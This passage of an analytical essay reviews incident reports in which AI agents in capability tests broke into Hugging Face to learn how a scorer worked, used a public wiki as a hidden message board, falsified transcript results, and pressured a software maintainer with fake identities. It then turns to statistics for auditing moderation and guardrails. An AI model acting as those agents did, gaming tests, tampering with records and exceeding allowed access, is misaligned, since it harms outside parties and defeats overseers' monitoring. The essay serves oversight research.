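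The figure of roughly 1,200 agents matches OpenAI's text search of ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July, which found the board's address in 1,196 transcripts. Of these, 1,074 came from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. An "agent" here is therefore one run of a model. METR's estimate that about 700 of these agents joined the attack is less certain because it comes from an AI classifier applied to the transcripts.

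OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, far fewer than METR eventually worked with. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether they were enough, METR drew random messages from the board and looked for their authors. Of 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only three to an agent in the set. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The search for known signs of intrusion had missed most of that activity, and METR discovered this only because it could compare the transcripts with a second record, the messages on the board.

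With the larger set, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a likely author. It concludes that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The sample supports this fairly well, because if 5% of messages had come from other agents, a sample of 100 would include one or none of them only about 4% of the time. But a sample from the board can't reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere, and METR found some communication on other services.

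The transcripts also have gaps. Some end early, and others lost some activity when the agent's isolated workspace was reset. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but couldn't remember sending. METR estimates that its transcripts contain a little over 90% of the board activity.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them. It looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for instance by running a clock command, and spaced the actions in between evenly. To test this method, METR hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, which makes the hidden ones easier to estimate. The order of the main events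 is therefore reliable, but actions a few seconds apart may be in the wrong order.

### Altered transcripts and uncertain motives

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain results that an agent had falsified. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Every case METR found was an obvious small-scale test, but METR can't rule out subtler cases. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because the false results entered the transcripts as the agents worked.

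OpenAI's report, published the same day, says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, but neither report says whether they are. METR's direct examples of altered transcripts are a good reason to keep an outside log like the one in *Hearsay*.

The two reports also differ on motive. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, while OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions. The agents' chains of thought are relevant to motive, but there was too much text for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it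 was reading, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception. METR also could not question the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. A record of when and why each run ended might have shown the cause.

### A test that AISI contained within an hour

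AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller case. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

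On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved.

That hour began with the alert, however, which came up to three days after the behaviour started. AISI says it detected the traffic through general monitoring after the fact, because it had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. The alert led the team to one run. To check the others for similar behaviour, staff scanned the transcripts automatically and had experts read them, which was much more manageable with 122 runs than with OpenAI's tens of thousands.

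AISI also worked with GitHub, where the agent proposed the code, to remove what the agents had left there. GitHub account names could in principle link the site's records to AISI's transcripts, though AISI doesn't describe comparing the logs. AISI still can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and calls the evidence so far mixed.

### Incidents that surfaced later

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past runs. It found that agents first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April, three weeks before the first message on the board. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level while the more serious kind rose sharply.

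OpenAI also compared the board with the test's results, which required records that shared a task identifier. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. This helps explain which agents looked for another way to pass.

OpenAI says hindsight improved its search's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, but gives no figure. Such a search is likely to be weakest on behaviour nobody has seen before. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that by 30 July OpenAI had found its agents also accessed accounts on four other services during the incident.

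Public traces revealed other activity. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that agents began using a German programming wiki as a message board in May and continued after its administrator started deleting their pages. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers counted about 17,000 suspected agent edits, apparently across several sites, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

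Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the researchers had found more affected websites. A public edit can show what someone posted and when, but the researchers could only infer that OpenAI's agents were responsible and would need OpenAI's own logs to confirm it.

The delay was also long in a reported case involving an Australian government portal. The access reportedly occurred on 18 June and was discovered in August, and notification followed on 10 September, 84 days after the access. None of the incident reviews above confirms these dates, and OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention the portal.

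| Case | Did a check fire? | Did anyone see it? | Could two organisations join their records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | yes, at both companies | yes, but OpenAI let the test continue in June | yes, by credentials, hostname and storage account |
| AISI test | yes, on 28 July | yes, within minutes | possibly, by GitHub account name |
| German wiki | not established | the wiki's administrator saw the pages; OpenAI employees knew for weeks | not established |
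| Australian portal | not established | not established before August | not established |

In the first two cases, the alarms came from general security monitoring of network traffic, account activity and service failures. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, so these cases don't show whether the classifiers would have raised the alarm sooner. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the activity. Although the question was outside METR's scope, METR thinks those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

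### Logs that expire before anyone looks

Keeping logs for 30 days, as DefenseClaw does with its local event file, would have covered the delay before the Hugging Face and AISI investigations began. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face nine days after the intrusion started, and AISI's alert came within about three days. Thirty days would have been too short for the Australian portal and the German wiki. If the reported dates are right, the portal incident went undiscovered for at least 44 days, and the log entries from 18 June would have expired by mid-July. The wiki activity began more than three months before OpenAI's confirmation. Six months, the EU's minimum for high-risk systems, would have covered all four delays.

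Investigators can compare two organisations' logs only for the period that both have kept. If one company keeps its logs for a year and the other for 30 days, that period is the last 30 days. Neither OpenAI's technical report nor AISI's account gives a retention period for the logs involved.

An operator can keep the relevant records from being lost by copying them as soon as it opens an incident. OpenAI preserved the package service's storage when it took the service offline on 5 July, which is probably why it could later date activity from April and May. It didn't copy the second message board until 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but can't rule it out. Copying is just as important before a clean-up like the one on GitHub, because removing what an agent left behind can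 also remove the evidence.

An operator that can't keep every transcript for years could keep a small index after deleting the full logs. The index would list the hostnames and outside accounts each run used, hashes of any credentials it handled, and the times. Those fields would have been enough to connect OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face's intruder, even if both companies had deleted everything else.

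## Content moderation records: what they say about missed harm

The administrator of the German wiki noticed the AI agents' pages by looking at the site. Social media platforms get similar outside help every day, because users appeal when a platform removes their posts and report harmful posts that it has left up. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, ask what a platform can work out about its automated moderation from records of these appeals and reports alone. All three work at Meta. Their paper is theoretical, with illustrative numbers in its examples and no tests on real data.

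### What successful appeals prove

The method needs four numbers, all for the same kind of content over the same period:

| Symbol | What it counts | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| D | posts the automated system removed | 1,000,000 |
| R | removals the platform reversed after an appeal | 47,000 |
| C | harmful posts the system left up and the platform removed after a user's report | 140,000 |
| b | the highest share of wrongful removals the platform has said it will accept | 3% |

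A removal is wrongful here if the platform's own policy, correctly applied, would have left the post up. Each successful appeal is a wrongful removal that the platform has admitted, so the number of wrongful removals, F, is at least the number of successful appeals, R. In the illustration, at least 4.7% of removals were wrongful, so the platform missed its 3% target.

Appeals data can give a lower bound on the error rate even though people who appeal aren't typical, which is the usual objection to using it. Some users never appeal, and others appeal everything. An estimate of the error rate has to assume that the removals nobody appealed resemble the ones somebody did, but a lower bound doesn't need that assumption. If most victims of wrongful removals don't appeal, the true rate could be 6% or 20%, but it can't be 2%.

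Some reversals aren't real admissions of error. The platform may restore a post as a goodwill gesture, or because the user supplied new evidence. If ε is the share of such reversals, then

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

and the platform has missed its target if (1 − ε) × R / D is greater than b. In the illustration, this holds unless ε exceeds 36.2%. The platform would have to be wrong about more than a third of the appeals it granted. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value, so that readers can judge for themselves whether it is plausible.

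The platform also doesn't have to wait for every appeal to know it has missed its target. The count of reversals can only grow, so the target is missed as soon as the count passes 30,000, when about 64% of the eventual 47,000 have arrived. If the system were bad enough to end up with 150,000 reversals, the platform would know after the first 20%.

### Where the argument can fail

The bound holds only if the two counts cover the same removals. If a platform divides the appeals it granted in March by the removals it made in March, some of those appeals will concern posts removed in February, and the result proves nothing. Agarwal and colleagues think such a mismatch is the most likely explanation when the check finds a problem. For example, a table of restored posts might mix successful appeals with posts the platform restored in bulk after a faulty classifier update. Matching each reversal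 to its original removal requires a shared identifier, as it does in a guardrail log.

The second reviewer must also see the same evidence as the first and apply the same policy just as strictly. A platform that restores posts whenever it is in doubt will reverse some removals that were correct under its policy. Finally, the platform must have set the target before it saw the results, and meant it to apply to these removals rather than to a long-run average.

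If the check finds nothing, that is not evidence of good moderation, because a platform could get the same result by granting fewer appeals without correcting any mistakes. The check also fails if the automated system and the appeal reviewers misread the policy in the same way, because the reviewers will then uphold the system's errors.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that an alarm based on comparing reversals with an audit hardly ever sounds, however bad the moderation gets. Many platforms would naturally make this comparison. Experts recheck a random sample of removals, and the alarm sounds when reversals exceed the highest number of wrongful removals consistent with that audit. Suppose a platform has 50,000 wrongful removals and its audit puts the number at no more than 60,000. Reversals can't exceed 50,000, so there is no alarm. If wrongful removals double to 100,000 and the audit's limit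 rises to 115,000, there is still no alarm. The alarm can sound only if the audit's limit is too low or the records don't match, so it detects measurement problems rather than bad moderation. The first check avoids this problem because its limit, the declared target, doesn't change when quality falls.

### A ceiling on recall

Users' reports reveal misses in the same way that appeals reveal wrongful removals. Each post that the system left up and the platform later removed under the same policy is a confirmed miss, so the true number of misses is at least C. If T is the number of correct removals, then

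recall ≤ T / (T + C)

At least 47,000 of the million removals were wrong, so T, the number of correct removals, is at most 953,000, and recall can't exceed 953,000 / 1,093,000, or about 87%. A platform that had promised to catch 95% of harmful posts would have fallen short of this target too. As with appeals, the platform should exclude any reports that didn't identify a real miss before calculating this limit.

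Calculating T from an audit's estimate of precision can produce a false ceiling on recall. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of 100 removals, all correct, and five confirmed misses. True recall is at most 100/105, or 95.2%. If the audit estimated precision at 95%, the calculated ceiling would be 95/(95 + 5), or 95%, which is too low.

The ceiling is valid only if T includes every removal of harmful content in the category. Platforms often have several systems that remove posts. If one removes hate speech and another closes the accounts that post it, counting only the first system's removals understates recall.

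### Why there are no results yet

The records are large enough to use. According to a European Commission report cited by Agarwal and colleagues, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The platforms reversed about 30% of those decisions, or nearly 50 million. The 30% figure covers only contested decisions, so it isn't an error rate for moderation as a whole. It also combines so many platforms and policies that it can't be compared with any one target.

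The Act's reporting templates require platforms to publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated removals and to explain how they calculated them, but don't require them to commit to a target in advance. The templates also don't define accuracy, so a platform could define it as the share of removals that nobody successfully appealed. That check would be circular, because the published accuracy would rise if the platform granted fewer appeals.

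Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that "accuracy" should be read as precision and recall. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless when harm is rare. If 0.5% of posts are harmful, a system that removes nothing is 99.5% accurate. They add that a platform can calculate recall if it knows the *prevalence* of harm, the share of all posts that are harmful. If 0.5% of a million posts are harmful and the platform correctly removes 4,000, its recall is 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%. The removal count alone is as ambiguous as the flag counts on a security dashboard.

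### Guardrails get fewer complaints

An AI guardrail is harder to check through appeals. Users may have no way to appeal a blocked prompt, and rewording it is usually quicker. Only decisions that users can appeal can be reversed, so the check can't find more errors than there are appealable decisions. Suppose a guardrail blocks 5,000 requests, users can appeal 50 of them, and the operator's limit on wrongful blocks is 2%. If all 50 appeals succeeded, the confirmed error rate would still be only 1%, so the guardrail would pass even if all 5,000 blocks were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want such a result reported as "uninformative" instead of as a pass.

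Reports of missed harm are probably scarcer too. Thousands of people may see a hateful post, and any of them can report it, but a conversation with a chatbot is usually private. A user who tricks the model into helping with a crime has no reason to report it. In the earlier example of the hostile web page, the user might never learn that the assistant had emailed their contacts to a stranger.

The recall ceiling holds even when few misses are reported, because it doesn't require a minimum reporting rate. If a guardrail correctly blocks 4,000 harmful requests and incident investigators later confirm 100 that it missed, recall is at most 4,000 / 4,100, or 97.6%. This limit is correct but not very useful, and to learn more, the operator has to review requests that nobody complained about.

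### Checking only what the filter flagged

In this section's running example, a guardrail checks 1,000,000 requests and flags 5,000. Reviewers read every flagged request and find that 4,000 are harmful, so precision is 80%. Nobody reads the other 995,000, so recall could be anywhere from about 0.4% (4,000 / 999,000), if all of them are harmful, to 100%, if none are. Neither extreme is likely, but the reviewers' results don't rule out either one.

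Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. Doctors usually do a biopsy, which is invasive, only when a cheaper test suggests disease, so they know much less about the patients whose tests looked normal. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented screening programme for 500 patients:

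| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer confirmed | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones, so missed cancers are underrepresented. Applying the cancer rate found in each group's biopsies to the whole group suggests that the scan caught an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, a recall of 57%.

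Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had this bias.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, doctors chose whom to biopsy more or less at random. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, note that the available data can't confirm this assumption, because it concerns information nobody recorded. If the assumption holds, precision needs no correction, and in the table it is two thirds with or without one. If doctors also considered symptoms, both precision and recall can be wrong.

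A guardrail operator can easily break the assumption that reviewed requests are a random sample. Suppose reviewers read 200 unflagged requests because users complained about them, and 20 are harmful. Applying that 10% rate to all 995,000 unflagged requests gives 99,500 misses and a recall of about 4%. The reviews are evidence of at least 20 misses, but the 10% rate can't be applied to all unflagged requests because the 200 weren't chosen at random. A log should therefore record why a reviewer looked at each request, as well as what the reviewer decided.

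*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the method for three screening tests, with a separate estimate for each combination of results. An operator with a classifier and a judge could do the same if the log has a row for each detector. But more combinations mean fewer reviewed requests in each, and the estimates soon become unreliable.

### Reading a random sample

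The operator can meet the assumption by choosing the unflagged requests at random. In the example, reviewers read 2,000 of the 995,000 and find two that are harmful. That is a rate of 0.1%, which implies about 995 misses in total:

recall ≈ 4,000 / (4,000 + 995) = 80%

Two is a very small number to build on. With slightly different luck, the same reviewers might have found none or five. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.012% to 0.36%, or from 120 misses to 3,590, so recall could be anywhere from 53% to 97%. The table gives the ranges for other results:

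| Requests read | Harmful ones found | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 100% | 69–100% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 89% | 59% to nearly 100% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 80% | 53–97% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 80% | 67–90% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 80% | 72–87% |

Reading four times as many requests roughly halves the width of the interval. An operator who wants to know whether recall has fallen from 80% to 75% would need to read far more than 2,000 requests.

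The first row is the easiest to misread. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample with no misses gives a misleading impression of perfect recall. Lawyers have the same problem when they need to know what a search of a company's files for evidence overlooked. If the operator only wants a minimum, the sample supports 95% confidence that recall is above about 73%. The table's range starts lower, at 69%, because it divides the 5% risk of error between the two ends.

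Cronin and Vickers found a real case of this in a study of a test for cervical cancer. The study had 435 participants and reported a corrected recall of 100%, but only 122 of the women had the definitive examination, which found no misses. By their calculation, a single miss would have cut the figure to 70%. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when few misses are known. Good screening tests normally have few known misses, and so do good guardrails.

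How many requests reviewers should read depends on what the operator wants to establish. If they read n requests at random and find nothing harmful, the miss rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a detector that has never raised an alarm, such as the one Wu ran for 26 days, 300 clean reports would mean that fewer than 1% contain a failure the reviewers could have recognised. In the main example, the operator would need a sample of about 6,700 requests with no harmful ones to show that recall is at least 90%. Even if true recall were 95%, the chance of finding none in that sample would be only about one in four.

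### Looking harder where misses are likely

Most of those readings are a waste of time, since 999 in 1,000 unflagged requests are harmless. Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on requests that scored just below the threshold. But such requests are more likely to be harmful than the rest, so each one has to count for less in the estimate. The rule is to weight each request by the inverse of its chance of selection:

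estimated misses = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here the sum covers every unflagged request that the reviewers read, yᵢ is 1 if request i is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and πᵢ is the chance that request i was sampled. A request with a 1 in 60 chance of being sampled stands for 60 requests like it.

Suppose that 15,000 of the unflagged requests scored close to the threshold. The operator again pays for 2,000 readings, but divides them unevenly:

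| Score | Unflagged requests | Read | Chance of selection | Harmful ones found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 15,000 | 250 | 1 in 60 | 12 | 12 × 60 = 720 |
| Lower | 980,000 | 1,750 | 1 in 560 | 1 | 1 × 560 = 560 |

The estimate is 1,280 misses and a recall of about 76%. Without the weights, 13 harmful requests in 2,000 would imply about 6,470 misses and a recall of 38%.

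The single harmful request in the second row adds 560 to the total. If the reviewers hadn't drawn it, estimated recall would have been 85%. Weighting can reduce the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. If there were 720 misses near the threshold and 275 elsewhere, this plan would be about as precise as a simple random sample of 5,000, with only 2,000 reviews.

Reading only the requests near the threshold would save an operator more money, but the other requests would then have no chance of selection, and the operator could not use the formula to estimate anything about them. This is a serious gap if the classifier makes confident mistakes, as Majhi and colleagues' classifier did on unfamiliar attacks.

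Pinterest measures harmful content every day by labeling a sample of posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had been running for more than a year. The system is more likely to select a post if many people saw it or if a safety model gave it a high risk score. A small constant in the formula gives every post some chance of selection, and posts with no score get the day's median score. A language model labels the sample, and people check some of its labels.

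At the same cost, using the risk score to choose posts made the share of harmful posts in the sample 6 to 11 times as large, depending on the policy. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence secret, so outsiders can't check the estimates. In a simulation, weighting by the score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Relying on the score too heavily widened the interval, and the most extreme setting made it 2.9 times as wide as the recommended one. Making the score much less accurate widened the interval by 63%, but the estimate stayed correct on average. An operator can therefore use a mediocre detector to choose the sample, as long as the log records each request's chance of selection. Nobody can reconstruct those chances later if the scores or the sampling rule have changed.

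### Outcomes that never happened

All of these methods assume that a reviewer can tell whether a request was harmful by examining it. For a blocked request, some of the necessary evidence may not exist. A reviewer can see that the prompt asked for something dangerous, but not whether the model would have complied or whether the user would have acted on the reply.

Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether the defendant would have failed to return, so a program that recommends release can't be scored on that case. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same obstacle for AI systems in general. The data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it is supposed to improve.

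Weighting can't fix this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the usual corrections need every case to have some chance of a known outcome. If every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, no similar defendant is released whose outcome could be used instead. Similarly, if a guardrail always blocks prompts that score above 0.95, the operator has no outcomes for those prompts, and weighting would require dividing by a probability of zero.

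Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. A guardrail operator may be able to do the same if two customers with comparable traffic use different thresholds. If the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.8, a prompt that scores 0.7 is blocked for the first customer and allowed for the second, and the second customer's records contain the outcome. An operator can also collect such outcomes deliberately by using observe mode.

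Human review creates a further problem, because a reviewer handling doubtful requests may look at the user's account history, which isn't in the guardrail's log. Two requests that look identical in the log may then have very different risks, so the one the reviewer allowed is a poor guide to the one they blocked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this case and obtains a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for which cases were selected, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

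### When the reviewers are wrong

Reviewers make mistakes, and the rarer the harm, the more their mistakes matter. If r is the reviewers' own recall, f is their false positive rate and θ is the true share of harmful requests, Dobi and colleagues give the share that they will label harmful as

measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

In the main example, reviewers judged two of 2,000 unflagged requests harmful. Reviewers who mislabel one in 1,000 harmless requests as harmful would produce that result, on average, even if the guardrail had missed nothing. The estimate of 995 misses could therefore be entirely due to reviewer error.

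If the operator knows r and f, it can turn the formula round:

θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

If r is 90% and f is 0.05%, the measured rate of 0.1% corrects to about 0.056%. This lowers the estimated number of misses from 995 to about 550 and raises the estimated recall from 80% to 88%. But measuring an f of 0.05% takes thousands of requests known to be harmless. Having a second person reread the few requests that the first reviewer called harmful takes less work. Finding the harmful requests that the first reviewer overlooked takes more work, because someone has to reread the whole sample.

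A second opinion helps less if both reviewers make the same mistakes. An operator that uses one model both as the guardrail's judge and as its reviewer will probably miss the same attacks twice and still report high recall. Human reviewers can also share a blind spot if they all learned from the same written guide.

Even a perfect reviewer can judge only what the log contains. If an operator stores the user's message but not the web page the assistant fetched, a reviewer will see only a request for a summary and mark it harmless. A random sample of single requests will also rarely contain every message of an attack spread over several turns. Operators can reduce this problem by sampling whole sessions, though reviewers then have more to read per sample.

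### Rare harms and new attacks

Random samples are also nearly useless for finding the worst cases. If the 995,000 unflagged requests include five from someone planning a mass poisoning, a sample of 2,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. Reviewers would have to read about 450,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Missing those five barely changes the guardrail's recall over all harmful requests, so an operator could accurately report 80% recall without knowing about them. Targeted searches and planted test attacks are more useful for such harms, although neither can measure how often real requests of this kind get past the guardrail.

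Recall estimates also go out of date. If attackers discover in April that a guardrail misses harmful requests written in verse, an accurate estimate for March may no longer apply. Daily sampling, as at Pinterest, can reveal the change sooner, but only if reviewers recognise the new attack.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers who work from a fixed list of known harms might miss harms that are not on it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) looked back at the first 15 incidents in a working AI agent system and found that the audit in place at the time could have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, the failure belonged to a category that nobody had thought to check. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 if they happened again. These were accidental faults in one system, and attackers who are trying to avoid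 detection would presumably be harder to anticipate. Reviewers should therefore be able to mark a request as strange without saying which rule it breaks.

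## Guardrails compared on the same text: what agreement and disagreement show

People can read only a small share of what a filter lets through, but a second filter can check all of it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran seven systems on the same sentences. Four were pretraining filters, which remove unwanted text from web pages before a developer trains a model on them, and three were chatbot guardrails.

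### Seven systems on the same sentences

The sentences came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers were mainly interested in mentions of gender and regional origin. At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences, and the researchers sampled another 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same pool of documents.

| System | Kind | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | filter, word list | racist and misogynist slurs |
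| Shutterstock | filter, word list | sexual vocabulary |
| Dolma | filter, classifier | toxic text |
| HateBERT | filter, classifier | abusive text |
| Llama Guard 3 | guardrail from Meta | 14 categories, including privacy and intellectual property |
| MD-Judge | guardrail from academic research | 66 categories in six domains |
| Qwen3Guard | guardrail from Alibaba | harmful text, with a separate label for "controversial" text |

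A simple rate of agreement would be misleading here, because two detectors that pass almost everything will agree almost all the time. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *MUSE* (2026), a paper on a platform for safety tests, a classifier and a judge model agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 exchanges, but kappa was only 0.65. From those two figures, chance agreement works out to about 95%. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), two classifiers agreed on 93% of 200 replies, a lower rate, but kappa was 0.84. That sample contained many refusals and many compliant answers, so chance agreement was about 56%.

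In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. Meta's Llama Guard agreed much less with these two, at 0.34 and 0.30. Both agreed more closely with the list of sexual words, each with a kappa of about 0.50, than with Llama Guard. These figures may leave out some sentences, because the paper reports 308,308 sentences in the combined set, but its two parts add up to 329,869.

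### Disagreements are not proven misses

Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 (1.5% to 4.2%) unsafe. These totals are not a reliable count of harmful sentences that the filters missed.

Many of the verdicts concern content the filters aren't designed to detect. About 69% of Llama Guard's were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters covers. MD-Judge's verdicts are more likely to show real misses by the filters, because it put 2,948 of the sentences in its category for representation and toxicity, which three of the filters also target. MD-Judge may still be wrong about those sentences. The guardrails are also meant for conversations with a chatbot, but the researchers gave them isolated web sentences as if a user had typed them. For Qwen3Guard, the researchers counted "controversial" verdicts as unsafe.

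Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. The researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the guardrails disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate their usual rate of false alarms. The researchers also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so a student could find a sentence offensive and still keep it. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.46.

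The pattern of results is little help in deciding whether to remove a text. For example, all four filters passed two advertisements for sex work and all three guardrails flagged them, so their rows in a log would match. But based on the annotators' reasons, one was removed for treating sex workers as commodities, and the other was kept because sex workers might feel unrepresented without it.

Agreement doesn't prove that a flag is right, either. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. The rates were 38% and 22% for Llama Guard, 48% and 33% for MD-Judge, and 68% and 44% for Qwen3Guard. Stranisci and colleagues interpret this as over-flagging. Their figures don't show how many sentences in each group were harmful, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in content.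 But if the guardrails do share a bias, a rule that accepts any verdict two of them agree on would repeat it.

### Ten moderation systems on documented failures

A test set that starts from known failures avoids the doubt about which texts are harmful. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and found 68 harmful chatbot conversations with enough published text to use. They also wrote a corrected version of each. All four researchers work at Giskard, a company that sells testing for AI systems. They ran ten moderation systems on both sets:

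| System | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Harmless conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
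| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |

The false positive rates in this table differ from those in the paper because its "FPR" column divides false alarms by all flags, which gives LLM Guard 40%.

Detection rates were low partly because misinformation accounted for more than a third of the incidents, and a filter can't recognise a false statement about a politician without access to the facts. Three general-purpose models did better when the researchers gave them definitions of the hazards in the test set. The moderation products didn't have those definitions. GPT-4o flagged 61 of the harmful conversations and five of the harmless ones.

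The test is also small, so Azure's 33 detections are compatible with a true detection rate from about 36% to 61%. For systems that process one message at a time, the researchers submitted both sides of the harmful conversations but only the chatbot's side of the harmless ones, so they didn't count false alarms on users' messages. Le Jeune and colleagues say that the collection isn't a quantitative benchmark. The results apply to the products of early 2025, and both the products and the models behind the comparison have changed since.

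*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a newer comparison of 33 systems from 17 developers, reports much higher scores. The leading systems caught 93% to 95% of directly harmful requests and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of harmless ones. The higher scores don't prove that filters have improved since 2025, because the newer test set leaves out borderline requests and RealHarm contains many failures that aren't about dangerous requests.

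Lakera's product appears in both studies, and its results depend heavily on the test. In the newer study, it caught 95% of jailbreaks but flagged 82% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. On prompt injections, it caught 96% and wrongly flagged 14%. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of the violations in one test set and 46% of the injections in another. An operator therefore can't assume a published miss rate will hold for different traffic.

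Separate scores also don't show how two systems would perform together. In RealHarm, Azure flagged 33 of the 68 harmful conversations and Granite Guardian flagged 34. Together they would catch 34 if Granite Guardian caught everything Azure did, or 67 if they never caught the same conversation. To work out the combined total, the operator has to know which conversations each one caught.

### Estimating total harm from two detectors

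Biologists use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many animals neither search found. They catch and tag some fish, release them, catch a second batch and count the tags. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen's work on fish in 1896 and Lincoln's on waterfowl in 1930. They note that it suits any search by two or more people or agents. For two detectors, A and B, the estimate is

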